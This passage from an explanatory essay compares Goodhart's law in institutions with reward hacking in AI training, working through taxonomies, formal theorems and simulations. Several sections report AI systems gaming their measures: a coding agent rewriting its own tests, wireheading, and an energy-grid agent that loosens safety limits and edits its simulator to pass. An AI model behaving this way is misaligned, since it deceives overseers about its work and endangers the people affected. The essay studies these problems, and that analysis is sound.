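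Breeding rats is a *normal* cobra effect because the agent changes the proxy through a cause that the regulator had overlooked. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects cases that would score well anyway. For example, a school paid for high exam averages could enroll pupils who would have done well anywhere.

Language models trained by reward can behave much like the rat farmers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends work on reward hacking from artificial reward signals to real regulations. It finds that a trained model can exploit gaps in the rules without being told to, because doing so raises its reward.

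### Inference problems and control problems

John and colleagues regroup the four types into two pairs. They call regressional and extremal Goodhart *inferential*. In both, the relationship between proxy and goal across all possible cases stays fixed, but the optimizer moves to cases where the proxy is a worse guide. They suggest that the extremal type may be the regressional type generalized to nonlinear relationships. Causal and adversarial Goodhart are *control* problems, in which some action changes the relationship itself. The adversarial type is then a special case of the causal type, in which the regulator and the agent have visibly different goals.

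This division is useful, and it applies to both institutions and machines. Choosing applicants by an exam and choosing among finished answers by a reward model's scores are both inference problems. Changing the grades and rewriting the tests are control problems.

But John and colleagues also want their general mechanism to cover all four types, and their argument for this is weaker. They say that when a robot acts on a faulty inference, it makes the measure worse, so even the inferential types are causal. Acting on an inference need not have that effect. A university that admits the applicant with a score of 4 has acted on an inference, but the exam will be just as informative next year. It would become less informative if schools responded by coaching their pupils, but that would be a further process.

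They also call the two control types "functionally equivalent", since the types differ only in the mechanism by which someone optimizes the proxy. Here, as in their reply to Bartlett, they accept that the mechanisms may differ.

### Does the taxonomy support a single mechanism?

All four types begin with an imperfect proxy and some pressure toward high values of it. In each, a high score becomes a weaker sign that the goal has been met than the regulator would have assumed from ordinary cases. The types differ in how the pressure leads to this result and in what a regulator can do about it.

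| Type | Needs an intervention? | Needs a second agent? | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | No | No | Correct the forecast; find a more accurate proxy |
| Extremal | No | No | Stop short of extreme values; study a wider range of cases |
| Causal | Yes, by the regulator | No | Select instead of intervening; check that the proxy causes the goal |
| Adversarial | Usually, by the agent | Yes | Keep the proxy secret |

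The four types fail the test that adaptation in finches and bacteria passes, because a change that stops one type can leave the others in place. Removing the noise from an exam would end the regressional effect, but pupils could still bribe the examiner. Removing every agent with its own goals would end the adversarial effect but leave the regressional one unchanged. Selecting on the proxy instead of intervening on it would end only the causal effect.

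Some remedies conflict. Garrabrant points out that if the only problem is regressional, the regulator should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. If there is an extremal problem, the regulator should stop short of that maximum. For adversarial problems, he tentatively suggests choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. He says this is not a good plan, partly because it leaves the extremal problem in place. A regulator that treats all Goodhart effects as one problem could easily choose a remedy that makes its actual problem worse.

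*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a more unified lesson from the research on proxies and reward hacking, including this taxonomy. It argues that the gap widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. That fits the exam example, where the expected shortfall grew from 2 to 3 as the score rose from 4 to 6. It fits the adversarial type less well, because a coach's record of players' heights may be accurate until the players learn what it is for and then become unreliable, even if the coach still records heights the same way.

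The regressional type may also not belong in the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. In the exam example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 among all applicants but only about 0.27 among those who score above 4, so the exam is much worse at ranking people near the top. But this happens because the remaining scores are close together. Each extra point of score still predicts half a point more ability on average at every level, so the relationship has not collapsed in the sense Goodhart meant. It also would not count as reward hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires the true objective to get worse. The regressional type is therefore the only one that affects every imperfect proxy, but also the one least like Goodhart's law, which is a problem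 for anyone who wants to use it to unify the four types.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest a looser connection between the types, which they think tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The adversarial type comes last partly because a weak search is unlikely to produce anything capable of acting as an adversary. That is reasonable when a search has to create its own adversaries, but in Hanoi people willing to game the bounty already lived in the city, and one cent per rat tail was enough to get them to do it.

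### Cases that fit more than one type

Manheim and Garrabrant use a teacher who changes grades as an example of metric manipulation, which belongs to the causal type. In a footnote, they add that this assumes the teacher is the regulator, and that the case is different if the teacher is an agent. Changing grades is therefore adversarial when a ministry, rather than the teacher, sets the measure.

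The coding agent that rewrites its tests is harder to classify. It sets the proxy directly, which is metric manipulation. If we count the model as an agent that training rewards, the rewriting is a cobra effect. It could also be extremal, because ordinary high-scoring attempts repair the software and only some unusual ones tamper with the tests. Demski and Garrabrant have the same difficulty classifying *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. They say it could be extremal or causal, and leave open whether it is a fifth type.

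It is also unclear whether the adversarial label fits a trained model, since the label depends on the model having a different goal from the regulator's. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* distinguishes its results from attacks by a hostile outsider, because the exploitation comes from the model's own training objective. Training can reward a model for exploiting a gap in the rules even when no one is working against the regulator.

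Even Britain's money stock is hard to assign to a single type. Garrabrant calls the adversarial type the primary mechanism behind the original law. But when the M3 equation failed in 1972 and 1973, no bank gained anything from M3 itself. The Bank's own reform had changed how M3 moved with incomes, which looks more like causal Goodhart. If Taylor is right that the older equations had merely left out a variable, the failure was also a case of model insufficiency. The later bill leak was the only clearly adversarial episode.

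The types overlap because three of them describe how a proxy can diverge from a goal (through noise, unfamiliar extremes or interventions), while "adversarial" describes who causes the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversarial agents work through the same three routes. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes sorting the causes by the three features in its title instead, none of which refers to an adversary.

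Comparisons between institutions and AI are more precise when they separate the route by which a proxy and a goal diverge from who or what is optimizing the proxy. An admissions office and a developer choosing among versions of a model both face the regressional route, and the same formula corrects both forecasts if its assumptions hold. Locking the gradebook and write-protecting the test files both work by blocking direct manipulation of the metric. A ministry can also keep schools from aiming at a metric by not telling them which results it will use. Secrecy doesn't work this way in training, because the rewards shift the model toward whatever scores well, even if no one has told the model what the measure is.

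## When optimizing a proxy does harm: the formal conditions

A proxy can track a goal well in ordinary data and still be unsafe to maximize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states mathematically that a positive correlation across observed cases does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. Researchers have proved several theorems about what else determines whether maximizing a proxy is safe. Some concern the proxy's errors, and others concern what an optimizer gives up to raise the proxy.

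### Heavy and light tails

The simplest model generalizes the exam example:

M = G + D,

where G is the goal and the discrepancy D can follow any distribution, not just a normal one. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analyze this model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. A regulator keeps only the fraction α of options with the highest M, and they ask what happens to the goal among those options as α shrinks. In most of their theorems D is independent of G, so the proxy is as likely to overrate a bad option by a given amount as a good one.

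The answer depends on the *tail* of D, which is how quickly large discrepancies become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution, but much more slowly under a power law, where the chance of a discrepancy above x falls in inverse proportion to some power of x. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

In the exam example, ability and luck were both normally distributed, so a high score most likely reflected some of each, and stricter selection kept improving results on the goal. If the discrepancy follows a power law instead, a huge score most likely comes from a single enormous error, and the option is probably about average on the goal.

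Two cases can be worked out exactly. In both, goal values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an option with goal value g passes a proxy cutoff t if its discrepancy (proxy minus goal) is at least t − g.

If the discrepancy is exponential, the chance of passing is proportional to e^(λg) once the cutoff t is above 1, where a larger λ means smaller errors. The options' relative chances of passing therefore don't depend on the cutoff. With λ = 10, the average goal among those that pass is 0.90 however high the cutoff goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless but harmless.

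If the discrepancy follows a power law, the chance of passing might be proportional to (t − g)^(−2.5), where t is the cutoff and g is the option's goal value. The best option is then 5.7 times as likely to pass as the worst at a cutoff of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at a cutoff of 11. The average goal among those that pass is 0.88 at a cutoff of 1.1, 0.64 at 2 and 0.52 at 11. This is a *strong* Goodhart's law, where a higher proxy predicts a lower goal among the top scorers. But the average goal only falls back toward 0.5, which the regulator would get by choosing at random, so too high a cutoff loses the earlier gains without doing further harm.

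The decline can begin early. For cases like this one, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep less than about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. This limit is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% without going below the limit would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any social statistic could reach.

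These limits assume that no option can be much better than the rest. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the thicker tail. When the goal's tail is thicker, a huge score usually comes from an exceptional option, and the correlation among top scorers approaches 1. When the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the correlation eventually turns negative, but in one numerical example this happened only around the top one in four million.

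A simulation in the same paper shows how an ordinary modeling mistake can produce large discrepancies between proxy and goal. A recommendation algorithm picks content for a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The goal is the user's satisfaction, and the proxy is an estimate of it that assumes the tastes drift more slowly than they do. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

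### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Assuming that a proxy's error is independent of the goal simplifies the mathematics, but real errors often depend on the goal's value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a slightly thicker tail for worse options. The options with the highest proxy scores are then mostly terrible, and the average value of the goal among selected options falls without limit as selection tightens. An auditor who checked only the proxy's bias and typical error at each value of the goal would miss the problem.

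Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They first let goal and discrepancy be jointly normal, with any correlation. For high cutoffs, the average goal among the cases that pass then grows in proportion to the cutoff, at the rate Cov(G, M)/Var(M), the ordinary regression slope. So under joint normality, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal before selection never turns harmful, however hard anyone selects on it.

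They call this effect *benign* because the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among top scorers while the goal still approaches its maximum. In their terms, an effect is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. This changes the meaning of "strong", so the two papers classify the same power-law case differently.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as selection tightens | 2024 label | 2025 label |
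| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law overall, larger when the goal is low | Falls to the minimum | Strong | Strong |

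The last row is Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case. For high cutoffs, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cutoff and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the cutoff divides the average goal by 4 if b is 3, but by 16 if b is 5. Lighter tails therefore do more harm here, whereas heavier tails are worse among independent discrepancies, so nobody can judge the danger from the tail alone.

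### Does a penalty on KL divergence help?

Developers penalize KL divergence to keep a language model near the kinds of answers its reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely as a safeguard if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

The proof shows how a model can raise its reward with little penalty. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. The original model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in a billion tries. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, the reward again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence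 drops to about 0.0003 nats. By giving answers with even larger errors, even more rarely, a model can reach any average reward with almost no penalty. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, because raising the average reward by about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

In the heavy-tailed case, the expected value of the goal barely changes because almost all of the model's answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean ending up no better than the original model. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not produce them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the expected value of the goal rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

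To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and added less than 0.03 to the average reward, so the string was not worth exploiting.

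This is decent evidence of light tails in those two models. It is weaker evidence about error, because a reward model's scores combine the goal and the error, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings. However, Gao and colleagues had found that the goal falls when developers optimize hard against reward models, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent.

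Kwa and colleagues give an example where light tails are not enough to keep the goal improving as selection gets stronger. The goal has a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals the goal except for mediocre options, those with a goal between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. An option that scores 10 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with an error of about 9, because a true goal of 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average goal among top scorers tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the best mediocre options need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but they are right that the goal stops improving however strong the selection.

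### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm without any measurement error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) introduced the limited-resources model that Neth uses. They proved that an optimizer that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves every uncounted feature at its minimum. If an uncounted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, so the proxy would not be at its maximum.

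This requires each uncounted feature to use up something that the counted features could use instead. That is often but not always true. For example, if good morale makes nurses faster, a hospital that counts only speed still has a reason to protect morale.

Having some features at their minimum is not necessarily bad overall. To show when it is, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

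Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong, using an example with two features. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. Overall value is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and resources limit the world to states where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a value of about 6.64. Now let the proxy be x alone. It is highest when y is 0 and 2^x is 19, so x and the overall value are both about 4.25.

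Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Suppose the optimizer raises x without reducing y for as long as it can, and only then starts to cut y.

| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Value 6 | Value 4 |
| Resources run out | (3.58, 3), value 6.58 | (4, 2), value 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (4.25, 0), value 4.25 | (4.25, 0), value 4.25 |

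Both paths rise and then fall, but the one from (3, 3) ends well below its starting value, while the one from (2, 2) ends slightly above its own. In the last stage of the second path, beauty falls by 2 units and happiness rises by only a quarter of a unit.

Compactness doesn't guarantee harm. It holds in this example, yet optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) raises the overall value because the lower bound on y limits how far y can fall. If y could fall to −10, optimizing the same proxy would reduce the overall value to about −5.7.

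Compactness is too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower limit. Neth uses an S-shaped function to map x + y to values between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking of all states unchanged. Optimizing the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds. A condition for harm should not depend on which numbers are used to represent the same preferences.

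Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible value, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that maximizing it eventually makes things worse than leaving them alone. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2). Neth calculates that maximizing the proxy from either point loses about 2.4 compared with the best state. Compared with the starting point, it loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

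One could object that Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. Once we know that the uncounted features end up at their minimum, the condition adds little beyond the claim that this would be worse than today. It is still useful because it replaces a hard question about how an optimizer will behave with an easier one about a particular end state. But it applies only in the long run, and Neth is clear that we cannot tell from the model how soon the decline begins.

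The example also suggests one reason to doubt that errors are independent of the goal. The error here is the proxy minus the value, x − (x + y), which equals −y. Once resources run out, the optimizer can raise x only by lowering y, so each increase in the proxy increases the error and lowers the value.

### Hitting the edge of what is possible

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall geometrically. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between situations by taking actions and collects reward along the way. Its policy determines how often it takes each action in each situation, and we can treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its reward rises fastest.

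A proxy reward and the true reward are then two directions. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between the two is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, which it can't cross, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls.

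Suppose the true reward points 60° to the right of the proxy, and the face deflects the policy 45° to the left. The policy then moves at 105° to the true reward. Each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos 45° ≈ 0.71 and changes the true reward by cos 105° ≈ −0.26. If the angle between the rewards were only 30°, the policy would move at 75° to the true reward, which would keep rising.

Under steepest ascent, which follows the fastest available increase at each point, the proxy rises more slowly along each new face than along the last. The deflection and the risk therefore both grow as training goes on.

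This leads to a stopping rule. The developer picks an angle θ at least as large as the true angle between the rewards, and stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its gain in the ideal direction. In the example, θ is 60° and the limit is about 0.87, so training stops at a gain of 0.71. If θ were 30°, the limit would be 0.5 and training could continue.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. Across 30,400 trials, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. That rate depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but the trials show that optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't always do harm. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it often halts optimization too early because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. On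 average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of world. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may not prevent the fall.

### Flawed proxies and limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify before a very capable agent could safely maximize a proxy. An agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random mostly achieves nothing, whereas one that understands its environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward may make the world worthless. The three researchers call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two agents.

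One example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A random agent would be very unlikely to do this, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. The minimum is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and 1/p, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. If p is tiny, the designer needs a long list of alternatives in case the preferred outcomes are unreachable.

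Marklund and colleagues think the total is prohibitively large, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. But the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward would yield about 0.01, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which would be manageable. Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but human preferences have much more structure.

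A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization. An agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available without any information. It then shifts toward policies that the proxy favors, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its original behavior. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will make the agent do better on the true reward than it did at the start. The only requirement is that some of the original policies may really be better than others.

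This is an existence result. It does not show that every flawed proxy is useful under weak pressure, how much pressure is right or how large the benefit would be. It also doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues, who use a KL penalty too, because Goldilocks' Law lets the designer choose a suitable proxy and assumes a finite set of policies and outcomes, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense.

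### What one would have to measure

These theorems apply to a hospital system or a language model only if it satisfies their premises. One case to check is a health ministry that rewards hospitals for short waiting times because it wants healthy patients. We can compare it with the coding agent that a developer trains to pass tests.

| Premise | Hospital system | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
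| Tail of the discrepancy | Have independent clinicians review records and follow up patients, especially at the top-ranked hospitals | Have experts grade many outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones |
| Dependence on the goal | Compare the largest errors at good and bad hospitals | Compare the largest errors on good and bad code |
| Uncounted features | Find out what hospitals cut to shorten waits, and how far it can fall | Track security and readability as the test score rises |
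| Angle between proxy and goal | Estimate how changes in practice affect both waiting times and health | Estimate the true reward of many different policies |

The first two rows require a measure of the goal on the same scale as the proxy, because M − G is meaningless if one is in minutes and the other in years of healthy life. Converting a quantity to logarithms can turn a heavy tail into a light one, so the ministry would have to choose units that reflect how much it cares about each difference.

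A model developer can measure the tails of the error distribution better than a hospital regulator can. The developer can draw hundreds of thousands of outputs from a model and grade the extremes, while a country may have only a few hundred hospitals, too few to tell reliably whether rare errors follow a power law. But training reaches much further into the tail than any sample does, so the developer also needs to know more about the tail.

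The ministry may find it easier to check for tradeoffs. Hospitals have budgets and staff rotas, so managers can often say which service lost nurses when another gained them. Licensing rules may also set a minimum quality of care, much as the limit at 0 stops the fall in Neth's example. It is less obvious what a coding agent gives up to pass more tests. It may use up limited time or output length, but making the code easier to read may also make the tests easier to pass, in which case the premise of a tradeoff fails.

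Measurements of a proxy made before anyone optimizes it may not hold afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions that it will guide. Training a model against a fixed set of tests raises only an inference problem, as the model moves toward new kinds of output. A hospital judged on waiting times also raises a control problem, because it can change how it records them. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave such adversarial responses to future work.

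So whether optimizing a proxy helps or harms need not depend on whether an institution or a machine is doing it. A hospital that already balances speed with careful treatment is in the position of (3, 3), and a waiting-time target could leave its patients worse off. A hospital that is both slow and careless is closer to (2, 2), and the same target could help it.

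## Selection that produces the effect without any gaming

Choosing by a proxy can mislead a regulator, or fill an institution with the wrong people, even when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. A hospital that hurries treatment to shorten its waits, by contrast, is responding to a target.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an education ministry pilots three reading programs and will adopt the one with the best result. All three would raise reading scores by 10 points, but the ministry doesn't know this. Each pilot gives an unbiased estimate with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 points. If the estimates are 7, 9 and 14, the ministry adopts the third program expecting a gain of 14 points and gets 10.

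Over many such rounds, the highest of the three estimates averages 13.4, so the ministry should expect to be disappointed by 3.4 points. Although each program's estimate is right on average, the highest of the three tends to be too high because an estimate is more likely to come out on top when its error is large and positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good programs, the top estimate would average about 18 points, which is two standard deviations too high, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also finds.

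In practice, options differ in true value, which weakens the curse without removing it. If the programs' true effects are 6, 10 and 14 points, the ministry picks the best one 73% of the time, and the program it picks still falls short of its estimate by 2.2 points on average. These figures follow from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original simulation, where an error had made the shortfall in this case look less than half as large.

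Their remedy is the Bayesian correction that works for exam scores. It requires an estimate of how much the options really differ, which a hierarchical analysis derives from the results themselves. If the pilots' results vary no more than their errors alone would produce, the analysis forecasts roughly the same gain for every program. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that a separate article took the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler.

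In the first example, every program adds 10 points, so the ministry expects too much from the program it picks but is no worse off for picking it. Selection does more damage when whatever raises the proxy also harms the goal, and when the winners are copied.

### How careful labs die out

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a scientific field in which universities want reliable findings but reward publications. The simulated researchers never cheat, and no lab changes its methods to get ahead. The field has 100 labs, which differ in three traits:

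- **Power:** the chance that the lab detects an effect that is real.
- **Effort:** the care it takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- **Replication rate:** how often it repeats a published study instead of testing something new.

At each step, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort), so careful labs work more slowly. One new hypothesis in ten is true. When a hypothesis is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability

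power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort).

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each of these papers earns the lab one point. With power at its starting value of 0.8 and no replication, the formulas give these results:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
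| 75 (starting value) | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as a lab at the starting value. It also publishes more true findings, 8 per 100 steps instead of 5, because it runs more studies with the same power. So this outcome is a failure only if the goal is a literature that readers can trust, which is reasonable but not the only possible goal.

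After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest of them. It then draws ten more and copies the one with the most points. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, with a small chance of a slight random change in each. The copying represents students who learn a lab's methods and then found their own labs.

When Smaldino and McElreath let only power evolve, it rose until labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. The researchers consider this result unrealistic because reviewers can check some aspects of power. But when they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

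They then added replication under favorable conditions. Labs could always publish a replication, which earned half a point, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. Effort still collapsed, and forcing labs to devote 25% or even 50% of their studies to replication only slowed the decline.

This happens partly because the simulation copies the best of ten labs. With enough replication, careful labs can score higher on average than careless ones. But some careless labs never get caught, and those have the highest scores. The lab that gets copied is therefore often a lucky one, like the winning reading program.

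One of the replication results was wrong, although the main conclusion held. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the program from its published description and found that the original code had ignored each lab's own replication rate. In the corrected version, labs turn almost entirely to replication for a time, because journals accept all replications and labs can do them carelessly. Once effort is low enough, careless new research benefits labs more, and replication declines again.

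The model is better evidence that selection can degrade a field than that it has done so. The program replaces one lab per step, so a run of a million steps covers about 10,000 successive lab lifetimes, whereas "publish or perish" goes back at least to the 1940s, about two careers ago. Larger inherited changes would speed up the decline. Smaldino and McElreath point out that deliberately copying successful labs would too, though selection would then no longer be the only cause.

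Their historical evidence has a similar limit. In 44 reviews of social and behavioral research from 1960 to 2011, the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over time. This shows that decades of advice achieved little, but not that research got worse. The lack of improvement also has other possible explanations. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, describes a model in which researchers who aim to maximize their career success should run small studies with 10–40% power, and half of the studies they publish reach wrong conclusions. Ambition and selection can produce equally bad literatures, so we cannot tell from the state of the literature which was at work.

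### Firms that never aimed at profit

Economists had long used the same kind of argument about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their owners intend. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road. If someone moves the gas stations to another road, the traffic moves there too, though no traveler has changed course.

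Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers relative to its capital. An economist could predict this change even though no employer decided to make it.

Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those hundred leaders might credit their lead to skill, although it came from chance.

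Alchian treated profit as the condition for survival and was not writing about Goodhart's law. A Goodhart effect appears once we regard profit as a proxy for something else, such as safe products. If some manufacturers sincerely believe that a cheaper material is just as safe, and buyers can't tell the difference, those manufacturers will tend to survive whether or not they are right. Alchian claimed only that the prediction doesn't require firms to have purposes, not that real firms lack them. Alchian's account also includes imitation and trial and error.

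### Best-of-n sampling and overfitting

The closest counterpart in machine learning is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change.

If 100 answers were equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring answer's score would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Real errors often have a pattern. If the reward model overrates long answers, best-of-n will return longer ones, even though the language model did not pad any of them to raise its score. But best-of-n can only pick from what the model has already written, so if none of the n attempts at a coding task edits the tests, it cannot return one that does.

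*Overfitting* occurs when a model matches accidents of its training data and so does worse on new data. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that this is the same phenomenon as schools teaching to the test. Early in training, a model improves on both its training data and new data. Later it keeps improving on the training data, but its performance on new data stalls and often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein called this the strong version of Goodhart's law and expected it in governments and economies too, wherever people become very efficient at pursuing a proxy.

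Sohl-Dickstein showed how this happens by fitting three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters could not pass through every point but followed them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters could just reach them all, but only by swinging wildly in between. The model with 10,000 parameters passed through them all and stayed smooth.

We can test whether an institutional case is overfitting by drawing a fresh sample from the same source and scoring it in the same way. If a school's pupils have memorized last year's exam, a new exam will expose this, just as new data expose an overfitted model. But if a reward model overrates long answers, it will also overrate long answers to new questions. In Hanoi, a second month of counting rat tails would have looked as successful as the first. More data of the same kind cannot reveal what is wrong with either proxy.

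In Sohl-Dickstein's description of training, the developer substitutes a limited set of examples for all the cases that matter, and a convenient objective for the real one. The first substitution causes overfitting in the usual sense, while most institutional examples involve the second. Equating Goodhart's law with overfitting is therefore right for a school whose pupils have learned one exam paper, or a ministry that adopts whichever program did best in a small pilot, but not for most of the cases people call Goodhart's law.

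The remedies differ accordingly. *Early stopping* means halting training once performance on held-back data gets worse. An institution can copy this only if it can measure something closer to the goal than its proxy. Enlarging the model often reduces overfitting too, as in the demonstration, but Sohl-Dickstein warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals would be a terrible idea. If the two phenomena were the same, it is hard to see why greater capability would have such different effects on them.

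### Three processes

These examples involve different ways for a high proxy value to become more common.

In *selection among fixed candidates*, the candidates stay as they are and the regulator keeps some of them. Best-of-n sampling and Alchian's wage example work this way. The lab simulation adds copying and small random changes, so the effects of selection can build up over generations even though no lab changes during its lifetime.

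*Reinforcement* changes the candidate itself, as when training changes a coding agent. A researcher can drift in the same way by keeping the habits that led to accepted papers without asking why they worked.

*Deliberate response* requires an agent that knows or guesses the rule and works out how to satisfy it. It can start before the regulator has rewarded anything, as it did when British banks prepared for the corset's return.

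Real cases often combine selection with adaptation to the measure. A developer may train a model by reinforcement learning and then use best-of-n sampling to choose among its answers, and a university may select researchers who are also planning their careers around its criteria.

### If intention is inessential, is the mechanism the same?

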